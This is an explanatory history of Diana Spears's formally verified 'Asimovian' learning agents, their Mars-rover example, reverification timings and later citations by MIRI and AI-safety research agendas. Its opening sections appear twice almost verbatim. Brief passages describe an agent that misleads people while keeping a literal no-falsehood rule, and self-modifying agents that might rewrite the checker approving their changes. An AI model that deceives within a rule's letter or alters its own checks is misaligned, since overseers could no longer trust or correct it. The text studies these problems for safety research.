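# Diana Spears's Asimovian agents and the history of formally verified safe learning

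## How Spears's Asimovian agents check what they learn

An Asimovian agent is a learning program or robot that can check, whenever it changes its own plan, whether the new plan still obeys rules its users set in advance. The computer scientist Diana Spears introduced the term in 2000, referring to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human being. Her work belongs to the field of formal verification, which uses logic or exhaustive search to prove that a system meets its specification. Engineers usually verify a system once, before they release it. If an agent keeps learning after release, the original proof does not cover its new plans, and repeating the whole proof after every change can take longer than the agent has. Between 1998 and 2006, Spears found some kinds of change that cannot break a rule and devised quick partial checks for others.

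Spears received her doctorate from the University of Maryland in 1990. She worked at NASA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology before joining the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, where she stayed from 1986 to 2001. She then taught at the University of Wyoming and later ran a company called Swarmotics. Her curriculum vitae (Spears, 2009) gives these details and her former surname, Gordon, which she used on the two papers that matter most here. Between using Gordon and Spears, she published as Gordon-Spears, as in *Formal Modeling and Supervisory Control of Reconfigurable Robot Teams* (Kiriakidis and Gordon-Spears, 2003).

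*Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon 2000) gives the fullest account of the method, and it won a publication award from the Naval Research Laboratory the following year. Spears wrote it partly in answer to a 1994 call by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni for practical ways to make software agents obey Asimov's law. The law is far too general for a machine to test, so she worked with narrower rules like "never delete a user's file".

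### Two rovers, a lander and two rules

Spears's running example is an invented mission modelled on Pathfinder, the NASA probe that landed on Mars. A rover called F collects samples far from the landing site. A second rover, I, carries them to the lander, L, and L sends data back to Earth.

Each machine's plan is a finite-state automaton, a set of states with conditions that determine which actions lead from one state to the next. F is either COLLECTING or DELIVERING, I is either RECEIVING or DELIVERING, and L is TRANSMITTING, PAUSING or RECEIVING. In each state the plan permits certain actions and leaves the choice among them open, and the next state can depend on what the other machines do. For example, if L is in TRANSMITTING while I is receiving, L moves to RECEIVING if it transmits and to PAUSING if it pauses. If I is delivering, L stays in TRANSMITTING.

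A behaviour here is an infinite sequence of actions that starts in an initial state and satisfies the conditions. For verification, a plan is the set of behaviours it allows.

Checking a property of the whole team requires a joint plan, in which each state combines one state from each agent's plan, such as "F collecting, I receiving, L transmitting". Three small plans give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations, and the number grows exponentially with the number of agents.

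A property is a precisely stated rule that every behaviour allowed by a plan must satisfy. Spears concentrates on two common kinds. An invariance property says that something must never happen, and her example, P1, is that rover I never delivers while the lander transmits, since the lander would then be taking in new data while sending out old. A response property says that one event, the trigger, must eventually be followed by another, the response. Her example here is P2: if F delivers, then eventually L receives. In the notation of temporal logic, where □ means "always", ◇ "eventually" and ¬ "not", the rules look like this:

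- P1 = □ ¬(I-deliver ∧ L-transmit)
- P2 = □ (F-deliver → ◇ L-receive)

Spears remarks that most readers could not tell from the diagrams whether the joint plan satisfies both rules, even with plans this small. Model checking can determine this automatically by searching through all the reachable states of a finite model. For P1, the search visits every action that the team can reach from an initial state and looks for the forbidden pair. P2 takes more work because only an endless wait for the response can violate it. A plan with finitely many states can run forever only by repeating a loop, so the checker looks for a reachable loop in which the trigger has occurred and the response never comes. If it finds one, it returns that behaviour as a counterexample. Here it found no violations, so both rules hold.

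This check is part of a longer cycle. A designer writes the initial plans, or an evolutionary algorithm produces them in simulation by mutating candidates and keeping the fitter ones. Before the mission starts, the model checker tests the plans against every property, and any plan that fails is repaired. In the field, the agents make one small change to a plan at a time, for example because a part has broken or the surroundings have slowly changed. After each change, the agent with the most computing power, in this case the lander, reverifies the new plan for the whole team by checking the properties again. If the new plan fails, the counterexample helps the agent choose a different change or a repair, and the cycle repeats until the mission ends.

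Repair has its own step in the cycle, but Spears gave no method for it and left it to future work. Without repair, an agent can go back to its old plan and try a different change.

### Changes that need no recheck

The quickest reverification is none at all, so Spears asked which kinds of change an agent could make without any. She called a kind of change *o* a safe machine learning operator for a property P if every plan that satisfies P before the change also satisfies it afterwards. With S for the plan and ⊨ for "satisfies":

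S ⊨ P implies o(S) ⊨ P

Deleting a transition between two states meets this definition for every property. So does narrowing a transition, which means removing some of the actions that lead along it. A plan satisfies a property when all the behaviours it permits satisfy it, and neither change can add a new behaviour. If L(S) is the set of behaviours that plan S permits, and o is either change, then L(o(S)) ⊆ L(S), so any property that holds for every behaviour in L(S) also holds for every behaviour in L(o(S)).

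This also holds for response properties, although Spears herself raises the worry that cutting a link between trigger and response would stop the response from arriving. A behaviour is by definition endless, so a sequence that cannot continue past the missing link is removed from the set of behaviours, along with its trigger.

However, an agent that deletes enough transitions ends up with a plan that permits no behaviour, and an empty plan satisfies every rule. The learner therefore has to check separately that L(S) is not empty. Spears acknowledges the need for this check, but her 2000 paper, published under the name Gordon, gives no procedure for it. She describes efficient methods as still in development.

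For example, suppose the lander's transmitter is damaged, and it deletes "transmit" from its allowed actions in TRANSMITTING. The transition from there to RECEIVING required L to transmit, so that transition disappears. The loop that kept L in TRANSMITTING while I delivered narrows to cover only pausing. Everything else stays the same. Because the change only deletes and narrows transitions, P1 and P2 still hold and nobody needs to run the model checker. The lander's own plan also still has a route to RECEIVING, through PAUSING.

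Adding a transition, or widening one so that more actions lead along it, can introduce behaviours that the old proof does not cover. If the agent adds a reachable transition that carries an action forbidden by an invariance property, that property fails. Some additions are harmless, but there is no general guarantee that an addition is safe.

Changes that move an action from one transition to another out of the same state fall between these cases. For example, if rover I is stuck beside the lander and can't go back to meet F, it could redirect the actions that used to take it to RECEIVING so that they keep it in DELIVERING for now. Spears proved that such moves preserve invariance properties as long as they make no new state or action reachable. A loop back to the same state meets that condition, and so does a transition that already existed. A new transition to another state may not, because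 it could make that state and everything beyond it reachable.

Response properties are more fragile, because they depend on what happens later as well as on what can happen at all. Spears gives a counterexample with a three-state plan and the rule that every action *a* must eventually be followed by *d*. In the original plan, taking *a* in state 2 leads to state 3, and every permitted behaviour obeys the rule. The agent then deletes the transition from 2 to 3 and lets *a* lead back to state 2. It has gained no new action, so every invariance property survives. But it can now do *b* once and then *a* forever, without ever doing *d*. Any change that might create a new endless repetition could break a response property in this way, so no guarantee can cover every move in her catalogue.

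All of this assumes a single plan, whether one agent owns it or the whole team shares a copy. When each agent keeps and edits its own plan, the guarantees for moves no longer hold, even for invariance properties. Suppose L deletes its transition from TRANSMITTING to RECEIVING and stays in TRANSMITTING instead. This is a harmless loop in L's own plan, but it lets the team reach a combination in the joint plan that it could not previously reach in the same way, with F and I both in DELIVERING and L in TRANSMITTING. From there, agent I can only deliver and L may transmit, which P1 forbids. Deleting and narrowing remain safe for separate plans, so agents can make those changes independently without anyone rebuilding the joint plan.

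### Rechecking only what changed

An agent restricted to deleting and narrowing could only do less than before. For the other changes, Spears wrote incremental reverification algorithms, which examine only what a change could have affected. They all rely on the old plan having already passed verification.

Her most general algorithm handles any change to where one action leads from one state. It first updates the joint plan, but only for the combinations that include the altered state. Then it searches again from whichever of those combinations the earlier search had reached, following only the altered action on the first step. What the team does before reaching the change stays the same, so the search can skip it for rules such as P1 and P2. In the worst case, the altered action leads back into the whole plan and the algorithm saves no work.

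Widening a transition in a single or shared plan allows something much cheaper. The two states already had a connection, so every new behaviour is a copy of an old one with a newly permitted action standing in for an old action at one or more steps. For an invariance property the agent need only ask whether any of the new actions is forbidden. For a response property the test has two parts:

- None of the new actions may be a trigger.
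- If all the old actions on the transition counted as responses, the new ones must all be responses as well, because some earlier trigger may have been relying on getting its response there.

The checks consist of a few comparisons between sets of actions, with no search through the plan, and their running time does not depend on how many states the plan has. A harmful change never passes the response test, but some harmless ones fail it, for instance where the response would have come a few steps later anyway.

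To measure the savings, Spears generated random plans for three agents, with either 25 or 45 states each and twelve joint actions. With 45 states per agent, the joint plan has 45³ = 91,125 states. She ensured that the plans initially satisfied the property by leaving out every forbidden action or, for response properties, every trigger. She tested five properties of each kind on six sets of plans each, for 30 runs per algorithm and kind of property. In one experiment, a random change altered a single agent's plan, and the team then had to rebuild the joint plan. In the other, the change widened a transition in a shared joint plan.

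The mean processor times for the check itself, in seconds and for plans of 45 states, were these:

| Change and property | Full search | General incremental search | Test for widening only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random change, invariance | 0.212 | 0.0005 | does not apply |
| Random change, response | 0.183 | 0.091 | does not apply |
| Widening, invariance | 0.205 | 0.000003 | 0.000002 |
| Widening, response | 2,870.08 | 2,423.55 | 0.000006 |

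Rebuilding the joint plan after a random change also became much faster, falling from 0.19 to 0.0006 seconds in the invariance runs. Some of the combined totals Spears printed for this experiment do not match their parts, so the separate figures are more reliable. None of the random changes broke a property, so the experiment measures speed but gives little evidence of how well violations are caught.

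Spears's most striking claim is a speedup of up to half a billion times. The figure comes from comparing the response test for widening, which took 0.000006 seconds, with a full search, which took 2,870.78 seconds (nearly 48 minutes), including combining the plan with the property. The arithmetic is right, but I would not read this as the typical gain.

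## How Spears's Asimovian agents check what they learn

An Asimovian agent is a learning program or robot that can check, whenever it changes its plan, whether the new plan still obeys rules its users set in advance. The computer scientist Diana Spears introduced the term in 2000, referring to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human being. Her work belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves, by logic or exhaustive search, that a system meets its specification. Engineers usually verify a system once, before they release it. If an agent keeps learning after release, that proof covers only its old plan, and repeating the whole proof after every change can take more time than the agent has. Between 1998 and 2006, Spears looked for ways around this problem. She found some kinds of change that cannot break a rule and devised quick partial checks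 for other kinds.

Spears worked at NASA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology before joining the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, where she worked from 1986 to 2001. She received her doctorate from the University of Maryland in 1990. After leaving the laboratory, she taught at the University of Wyoming and later ran a company called Swarmotics. These details come from her curriculum vitae (Spears, 2009), which also gives her former surname, Gordon. Her main papers on Asimovian agents were published under that name, while some later work, such as *Formal Modeling and Supervisory Control of Reconfigurable Robot Teams* (Kiriakidis and Gordon-Spears, 2003), uses Gordon-Spears.

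*Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon 2000) gives the fullest account of the method and won a publication award from the Naval Research Laboratory the following year. Spears wrote it partly in response to a 1994 call by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni for practical ways to make software agents obey Asimov's law. The law is too general for a machine to test, so she worked with narrower rules like "never delete a user's file".

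### Two rovers, a lander and two rules

Spears's running example is an invented mission modelled on Pathfinder, the NASA probe that landed on Mars. A rover called F collects samples far from the landing site. A second rover, I, carries them to the lander, L, which sends data back to Earth.

Each machine's plan is a finite-state automaton, which has a finite set of states and conditions that specify which actions lead from one state to the next. F is either COLLECTING or DELIVERING, I is either RECEIVING or DELIVERING, and L is TRANSMITTING, PAUSING or RECEIVING. In each state the plan permits certain actions but doesn't determine which one the machine takes, and the next state can depend on what the other machines do. For example, when L is in TRANSMITTING and I is receiving, L moves to RECEIVING if it transmits and to PAUSING if it pauses. If I is delivering, L stays in TRANSMITTING.

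A behaviour here is an infinite sequence of actions that begins in an initial state and satisfies the conditions. For verification, a plan is the set of behaviours it permits.

Checking a property of the whole team requires a joint plan, in which each state combines one state from each agent's plan, such as "F collecting, I receiving, L transmitting". Three small plans with 2, 2 and 3 states give 12 combinations, and the number grows exponentially as agents join.

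A property is a precisely stated rule that every behaviour allowed by a plan must satisfy. Spears concentrates on two common kinds. An invariance property is a rule that something must never happen. Her example, P1, is that rover I never delivers while the lander transmits, since the lander would then be taking in new data while sending out old. A response property is a rule that one event, the response, must eventually follow another, the trigger. Her example here is P2: if F delivers, then eventually L receives. In the notation of temporal logic, where □ means "always", ◇ "eventually", ∧ "and" and ¬ "not", the rules look like this:

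- P1 = □ ¬(I-deliver ∧ L-transmit)
- P2 = □ (F-deliver → ◇ L-receive)

Spears remarks that most readers could not tell from the diagrams whether the joint plan satisfies P1 and P2, even with plans this small. Model checking determines this automatically by searching all the reachable states of a finite model. For P1, the checker visits every action that the team can reach from an initial state and looks for the forbidden pair. P2 takes more work because only an endless wait can violate it. A plan with finitely many states can run forever only by repeating a loop, so the checker looks for a reachable loop in which the trigger has occurred and the response never comes. If it finds one, it returns the offending behaviour as a counterexample. Here it found no violation of either rule.

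This check is part of a longer cycle. A designer writes the initial plans, or an evolutionary algorithm produces them in simulation by mutating candidates and keeping the fitter ones. Before the mission starts, the model checker tests the plans against every property, and any plan that fails is repaired. In the field, the agents make one small change to a plan at a time, for example because a part has broken or the surroundings have slowly shifted. After each change, the agent with the most computing power, in this case the lander, does the reverification for the whole team, which means checking the properties again on the new plan. If the new plan fails, the counterexample helps the agent choose a different change or a repair, and the cycle repeats throughout the mission.

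The cycle includes a repair step, but Spears left the method for it to future work. Without repair, an agent can go back to the old plan and try a different change.

### Changes that need no recheck

The quickest reverification is none at all, so Spears asked which kinds of change an agent could make without any. She called a kind of change *o* a safe machine learning operator for a property P if every plan that satisfies P before the change also satisfies it afterwards. With S for the plan and ⊨ for "satisfies":

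S ⊨ P implies o(S) ⊨ P

Deleting a transition between two states meets this definition for every property. So does narrowing a transition, which means removing some of the actions that lead along it. A plan satisfies a property when all the behaviours it permits satisfy it, and neither change makes the plan permit a new behaviour. If L(S) is the set of behaviours that plan S permits, then L(o(S)) ⊆ L(S) for either change o, so any property that holds for every behaviour in L(S) also holds for every behaviour in L(o(S)).

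This holds even for response properties, although Spears herself raises the worry that cutting a link between trigger and response would stop the response from arriving. A behaviour is defined as an endless sequence, so a sequence that reaches the missing link and cannot continue is no longer in the set of behaviours, and its trigger is removed with it.

However, an agent that deletes enough transitions ends up with a plan that permits no behaviour, and an empty plan satisfies every rule. The learner therefore has to check separately that L(S) is not empty. Spears points this out, but her 2000 paper, published under the name Gordon, contains no procedure for the check. She describes efficient methods as still in development.

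As an example of a safe change, suppose the lander's transmitter breaks and it responds by deleting the action "transmit" from what it may do in TRANSMITTING. The transition from TRANSMITTING to RECEIVING required L to transmit, so that transition disappears. The loop that kept L in TRANSMITTING while I delivered narrows to cover only pausing. Since the change only deletes and narrows transitions, P1 and P2 still hold and nobody needs to run the model checker. The lander's own plan still has a route to RECEIVING through PAUSING.

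Adding a transition, or widening one so that more actions lead along it, can instead create new behaviours, which the old proof does not cover. If the agent adds a reachable transition that carries a forbidden action, an invariance property fails. Some additions are harmless, but there is no general guarantee that an addition will be safe.

Some changes fall between these cases because they move an action from one transition to another out of the same state. For example, if rover I is stuck beside the lander and can't go back to meet F, it could redirect the actions that used to take it to RECEIVING so that they keep it in DELIVERING for now. Spears proved that such moves preserve invariance properties as long as they make no new state or action reachable. A loop back to the same state meets that condition, as does a transition that already existed. A new transition to another state may not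 meet it, because everything beyond that state could become reachable too.

Response properties are easier to break than invariance properties, because they depend on what happens later as well as on what can happen. Spears gives a counterexample with a small plan and the rule that *d* must eventually follow every *a*. In the original plan, taking *a* in state 2 leads to state 3, and every permitted behaviour obeys the rule. The agent then deletes the transition from 2 to 3 and makes *a* lead back to state 2. It has gained no new action, so every invariance property still holds. But it can now do *b* once and then *a* forever, without *d* ever following. Any change that might create a new endless repetition could break a response property in this way, so none of the moves in her catalogue is guaranteed to preserve all response properties.

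These results assume a single plan, whether one agent owns it or the whole team shares a copy. When each agent keeps and edits its own plan, the guarantees for moves no longer hold, even for invariance properties. For example, L might replace its transition from TRANSMITTING to RECEIVING with one that stays in TRANSMITTING. This loop is harmless in L's own plan, but it lets the joint plan reach a new combination in which F and I are both in DELIVERING and L is in TRANSMITTING. From there, agent I can only deliver and L may transmit, which P1 forbids. Deleting and narrowing remain safe for separate plans, so agents can make those changes independently without rebuilding the joint plan.

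### Rechecking only what changed

An agent that could only delete and narrow would never gain a new behaviour. For the other changes, Spears wrote incremental reverification algorithms, which examine only what the change could have affected. They all rely on the old plan having already passed verification.

Her most general algorithm handles any change to where one action leads from one state. It first updates the joint plan, changing only the combinations that include the altered state. Then it searches again from those combinations (if the earlier search had reached them), following only the altered action on the first step. The team's behavior before it reaches the change stays the same, so the search can skip it for rules such as P1 and P2. In the worst case, the altered action leads back into the whole plan and the algorithm saves no work.

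Widening a transition in a single or shared plan allows something much cheaper. The two states already had a connection, so every new behaviour is a copy of an old one with a newly permitted action standing in for an old action at one or more steps. For an invariance property the agent need only ask whether the rule forbids any of the new actions. For a response property it asks two things:

- None of the new actions may be a trigger.
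- If all the old actions on the transition counted as responses, the new ones must all be responses as well, because some earlier trigger may have been relying on getting its response there.

The agent makes only a few comparisons between sets of actions, without searching the plan, and the time they take does not depend on how many states the plan has. No harmful change passes the response test, but some harmless ones fail, such as those where the response would still have come a few steps later.

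To measure the savings, Spears generated random plans for three agents, with either 25 or 45 states each and twelve joint actions. At the larger size, the joint plan has 45³ = 91,125 states. She made the plans satisfy the property at the outset by leaving out every forbidden action or, for response properties, every trigger. She tested five properties of each kind with six sets of plans apiece, for 30 runs of each algorithm. In one experiment, a random change altered a single agent's plan, and the team then had to rebuild the joint plan. In the other, the change widened a transition in a shared joint plan.

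The mean processor times for the check itself, in seconds and for plans of 45 states, were these:

| Change and property | Full search | General incremental search | Test for widening only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random change, invariance | 0.212 | 0.0005 | does not apply |
| Random change, response | 0.183 | 0.091 | does not apply |
| Widening, invariance | 0.205 | 0.000003 | 0.000002 |
| Widening, response | 2,870.08 | 2,423.55 | 0.000006 |

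Rebuilding the joint plan after a random change also became much faster, dropping from 0.19 seconds to 0.0006 in the invariance runs. Some of the combined totals Spears printed for this experiment do not match their parts, so the separate figures are more reliable. None of the random changes broke a property, so the experiment measured speed but hardly tested whether the agents would catch violations.

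Spears's most striking result is a speedup of up to half a billion times. It compares the response test for widening, which took 0.000006 seconds, with a full search that includes the step of combining the plan with the property, which took 2,870.78 seconds, or nearly 48 minutes. The figure is correctly calculated but is a poor guide to the typical gain, because the full search went on to list every violation it could find, 12,553 on average, and each one set off a further search. After the random changes, which caused no violations, the same full search on plans of the same size took 0.18 seconds. The response test would still be roughly 30,000 times faster than that. The general incremental search, which also listed every violation, took only about 16 per cent less time than the full search after widening, and the difference was not statistically significant.

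The quick test also raises false alarms, rejecting changes that would have done no harm. These made up half of its verdicts on the 45-state plans and a third on the 25-state plans. Spears replies that the test is so fast that an agent could try many alternative changes in less time than one full search takes. She is right about the speed, but the agent still discards harmless adaptations. She also suggests running a slower search whenever the quick test rejects a change. The quick test rejected 73 per cent of changes in her experiment, so the slower search would have run most of the time.

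Spears also programmed the rover mission itself, with the machines taking turns to learn, and reports significant speedups but gives no figures. In another program, two agents competed at a board game while one evolved its strategy. She took the board game program as an early sign that the approach would work for other kinds of rules.

### The 1998 paper and the 2006 chapter

The idea of learning operators that preserve properties goes back to *Well-Behaved Borgs, Bolos, and Berserkers* (Gordon, 1998), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. The agents in that paper have finite lifetimes, so their behaviours end. Spears turned to endless behaviours in 2000. The 1998 paper also covers changes to the vocabulary of actions in which a plan is written, including abstraction. The 2000 paper omits this class of change.

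In 2006 she returned to the subject in "Assuring the Behavior of Adaptive Agents", a chapter in *Agent Technology from a Formal Perspective* (Rouff, Hinchey and colleagues, 2006). She co-edited the book, which was part of a NASA series of monographs. In the preface, the editors describe the chapter as covering automaton plans that evolve, operators with a guarantee in advance, and incremental reverification for teams of agents, all of which also describes the 2000 paper. They mention no new kind of guarantee and no method of repair. The book clearly gave her work a new setting, alongside other ways of verifying agents, such as theorem proving, and ahead of two chapters on NASA's own systems.

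## Who cited the work in AI safety, and for what

Spears took the question behind her method, how a machine can carry out an order without doing damage, from Weld and Etzioni's *The First Law of Robotics* (1994). Weld and Etzioni imagined a robot that fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway, and a program that frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files without backing them up. They wanted to know what counts as harm, how an agent can avoid it without an unworkable amount of computation, what it should do when avoiding harm conflicts with its goal, and when it should stop people from harming themselves.

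### Harm as a limit on plans

Weld and Etzioni defined two kinds of constraint. A *dont-disturb* constraint gives a condition that the agent must never make false. A *restore* constraint lets the agent upset the condition while it works, as long as it puts things right by the end. Suppose W₀ describes the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after the agent's j-th action. A sequence of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every way θ of filling in the variables in C:

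if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

Under a dont-disturb constraint, the agent must avoid causing new violations but need not repair old ones. If the constraint is that nobody else can read a user's files, and others can already read one of them, the agent may leave that file alone. An invariance property in Spears's sense is stricter, because a state that breaks the rule counts as a violation whoever caused it. Weld and Etzioni chose the weaker version because any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent, whereas no algorithm can always determine whether a set of standard constraints on behaviour contradicts itself.

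Their planner keeps the computation manageable by testing each action before adding it to a plan. It compares every effect of the action with every constraint, and the time for each comparison grows with the number of facts the action changes multiplied by the length of the constraint. For example, if every file must either exist or have a copy on tape, deleting a paper that has no copy would violate the constraint. The planner can either copy the paper to tape first or reject the deletion and look for another way to free the space. If the harmful effect occurred only in certain circumstances, the planner could also prevent those circumstances.

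Weld and Etzioni settled conflicts with a fixed ranking in which dont-disturb constraints override the user's orders, and those orders override restore constraints. They only sketched what an agent should do about people who endanger themselves, and they guessed that users would find such a watchful agent "extremely annoying".

Spears's rule "never delete a user's file" is close to Weld and Etzioni's own example, but they assumed that the agent knows the starting state completely, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has exactly the predicted effects. Their agent makes a plan, checks it as it goes and does not learn. Spears's rovers follow plans that run indefinitely, act alongside other machines, and change their plans through learning after the first check. A restore constraint applies at the end of a plan, so it would be little use to a rover whose plan never ends.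 Response properties can apply to such a plan because they require one event to eventually follow another.

Weld and Etzioni ended by asking how to drop the assumptions of a static world and complete information. Spears partly relaxed the first assumption by modelling several agents at once, but her checks still require a complete finite model of what the team can do.

### A small community in 2002

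By 2002 other researchers were also asking how to keep learning agents safe. That March, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) devoted one of its nine spring symposia in Palo Alto to the subject. The proceedings, *Safe Learning Agents*, contain ten papers, and the contributors disagreed about which kinds of learning could be safe. One argued that reinforcement learning was a poor candidate because the behaviour that emerges from training is hard to predict and analyse, and recommended learning methods based on logic.

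Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, took the opposite view. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, and they made this safe by limiting what the learner could try. Engineers first build several controllers using a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that helps them prove that a system settles down or stays within bounds. The learner then chooses when to switch between the controllers, which are designed so that every possible pattern of switching is safe.

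This is similar to Spears's safe machine learning operators in that a person proves something in advance about every option open to the learner, which can then choose among them without a new proof each time. The similarity isn't evidence of borrowing, though, because control engineers already used Lyapunov methods widely.

Other contributions dealt with practical problems that Spears had also faced. One contributor complained that most research on safe learning ignored both how long learning takes and the timing of the learned behaviour. Spears's measurements of reverification time were at least a partial exception. In one experiment, a planning program solved far fewer problems when it had to use what it learned almost immediately. Chien's invited talk *Learning Space Exploration Agents* (2002) dealt with the same kind of mission as Spears's running example. *User-Agent Value Alignment*,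 also in the proceedings, is about how to get a machine to serve a user's aims when the two represent the problem in different terms.

Later that year, Spears drew on this symposium in a three-page chapter, *Asimov's Laws: Current Progress* (Gordon-Spears, 2002). She began with the distrust that commercial and military decision-makers felt towards fully autonomous agents, and asked what researchers could do about it. The chapter appeared in a Springer volume she co-edited, from a workshop on formal approaches to agent-based systems held in Greenbelt, Maryland, in October 2002. Two other short pieces on the theme follow hers, James P. Hogan's *Asimov's Laws* (2002) and Yoji Kondo's *On Laws of Robotics* (2002).

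Spears's chapter has fifteen references. Four are to papers from the symposium, including the work by Perkins and Barto and the paper on value alignment, and four are to her own work. She also cites Peter Turney's 1991 article "Controlling super-intelligent machines", so she knew of that discussion long before the organisations that now study it cited her. Her citations of the symposium papers are not evidence that the other speakers were using her methods.

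*Asimovian Multiagents*, a later paper on teams of people and software agents, lists her 2000 paper among its references. It deals with situations where agents and people may both have imperfect information, which her finite models leave out. An agent that does not know the facts cannot tell whether an order will cause harm, so it has to notice its uncertainty and resolve it while still obeying the laws. The paper thus takes up the question about incomplete information that Weld and Etzioni had left open.

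### A technique for MIRI to extend

The clearest citation in AI safety came in August 2014 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied how to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. An AGI would be able to pursue its goals across a very wide range of situations. MIRI had been consulting verification researchers that year, and its *Research Updates* (March 2014) lists interviews with Bob Constable on programs that are correct by construction and with Armando Tacchella on safety in future AI systems.

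MIRI's August post proposed, as one early step towards engineering a safe AGI, extending existing techniques for formal verification, especially those that might cope with complicated systems that keep adapting. Its two examples were higher-order program verification and "Spears' (2000, 2006) incremental reverification", citing her 2000 paper and 2006 chapter. Incremental reverification was the right part of her work to cite, since it addresses systems that keep changing after they are first verified. But the mention is brief, and MIRI did not explain how the technique might be extended to an AGI.

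MIRI called this kind of research verification-directed. It seeks tools that give people more confidence that a complex system matches its specification. The post's other examples include making AI systems easier to inspect, designing hardware and software for verification from the start, and building libraries of verified code. Requirements-directed research starts earlier, by asking what people would want from an AGI and what kinds of agent could provide it. Researchers then build simple mathematical models of such agents to find gaps in their understanding.

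MIRI described its approach as "mostly requirements-directed" and gave several reasons. It expected requirements-directed work to improve understanding of the whole problem and so help researchers choose what to do next. The field was also much less crowded, with no established open problems and no obvious place to publish, so even basic questions might yield quick results. Finally, MIRI thought that engineering advances often begin in mathematics, and that AGI safety was only just reaching that stage.

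Another reason is that, as MIRI pointed out, verification cannot make a system safe if people do not understand what kind of system they want. For example, a programmer might translate a rule against deception as "don't communicate information you believe to be false", which still permits lies of omission and statements that are literally true but misleading. Spears's algorithms could preserve that rule through a thousand changes, and the agent could still mislead people. MIRI regarded the two kinds of research as complementary, so its choice was not a rejection of her approach.

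One of MIRI's requirements-directed projects was closely related to Spears's subject. Its goal was to guarantee the stability of intelligent agents that modify themselves, including "the module that approves self-modifications". Simple models of such agents had a problem that MIRI called the Löbian obstacle. Roughly, an agent that reasons by formal proof cannot, in the obvious way, prove that a successor with equally powerful reasoning will prove only true things.

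Spears's agents avoid this obstacle because learning changes only their plans. The model checker that approves those plans stays the same, and it has to analyze only a finite automaton, which is much simpler than the checker itself. This is a large part of why her guarantees are possible, but it also means her results offer little help with an agent that rewrites its own checker, the case that worried MIRI.

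### Partial programs

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which *AI Magazine* had printed in 2015, brought Spears's work to a larger audience. An earlier version accompanied an open letter supporting such research, which more than 8,000 people signed. The signatures show wide support for the agenda as a whole, but not how many signatories knew Spears's chapter, which is one of many references.

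The citation comes in a passage on verification. Russell and colleagues explain that engineers can prove things about ordinary software because they know the machine it runs on, whereas a robot works in surroundings its designers only partly know. Designers therefore give the robot the ability to learn, which makes verification even harder. Statistical guarantees for learning exist, but most apply to unrealistically simple settings and even then require enormous amounts of data. As examples of progress, Russell and colleagues mention work on verifying neural networks and "the notion of partial programs", which they say "allows the designer to impose arbitrary 'structural' constraints on behavior". They support the claim about partial programs by citing Spears's 2006 chapter and a 2002 paper by David Andre and Russell.

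In Andre and Russell's work, a partial program leaves some choices open for reinforcement learning to fill in. For example, a designer could write a program that makes a rover collect a sample, deliver it and start again, but lets the rover learn from experience which sample to take and which route to follow. Whatever the rover learns, it cannot deliver a sample before collecting one, because the program fixes the order of those steps.

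The term "partial program" fits part of Spears's work. Her plans are automata that leave some choices of action open, and an agent that settles some of these choices narrows its plan, which is always safe.

In a partial program, the designer's structure stays fixed and the learner works inside it, whereas Spears let the learner change the structure itself. Most of her algorithms check what those changes might have broken. Her properties are also separate from the plan, so the agent has to check whether the plan satisfies them. The term "partial programs" describes the restrictions built into her plans but not reverification, which MIRI had rightly picked out as the part worth extending.

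Russell and colleagues discuss systems that "modify, extend, or improve themselves" in a later passage on long-term research, where they describe the same obstacle to self-verification that concerned MIRI. They do not cite Spears there, although reverification is more relevant to that passage than to partial programs. Her agents changed themselves only in a very limited way, but the main purpose of her method was to check each change before relying on it.

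The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose president was Tegmark, also produced a longer document, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. It cites Spears's 2006 chapter in the same sentence about partial programs as the agenda, word for word, so it adds no second opinion of her work. Soon after the citation, it raises a doubt about the whole approach, which is that standards and methods from software engineering may give more confidence in large AI systems than formal verification can.

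Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, gave feedback on its August post and on the research agenda, and the longer survey thanks him for a list of projects. He may have helped bring Spears to the attention of Russell and colleagues, but none of the documents describes how they found her chapter. They cited it for a different purpose than MIRI did, which suggests that they did not simply copy the reference.

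Research agendas still include the general problem. Russell and Tegmark served on the expert planning committee for *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), which has a section on verification. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updated that agenda partly because autonomous agents had become more capable and more widely used. Continuing interest in verification is not in itself evidence that Spears influenced either document.

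## Which ideas reappear in shielding and verified reinforcement learning

The research agendas recommended building on Spears's method. Meanwhile, robotics and verification researchers were developing their own ways to make reinforcement learning safe, some of which share ideas with hers. A group around Armando Tacchella at the University of Genoa, which cited Spears, checked policies after learning and repaired the ones that failed. Shielding and a proof-based method from Carnegie Mellon University also resemble parts of her work, but the papers that introduced them do not cite her.

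### Checking a learned policy and repairing it

In *Safe Learning with Real-Time Constraints* (2010), Metta, Natale and colleagues studied a robot that played air hockey against a person. The robot had to act in real time and learn to concede fewer goals, while its control system stayed safe throughout. They modelled the system with automata, checked it with verification tools, and found that safety did not greatly reduce how well the robot played. They cite Spears's 2000 paper, along with a standard textbook on model checking and Perkins and Barto's work on Lyapunov functions. The Spears citation documents a link between her work and verified robot learning, but it does not by itself show how much of the method came from her.

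Tacchella, a co-author, was also among the researchers MIRI interviewed in early 2014, a few months before it recommended extending incremental reverification. He could have told MIRI about Spears, but no document confirms this.

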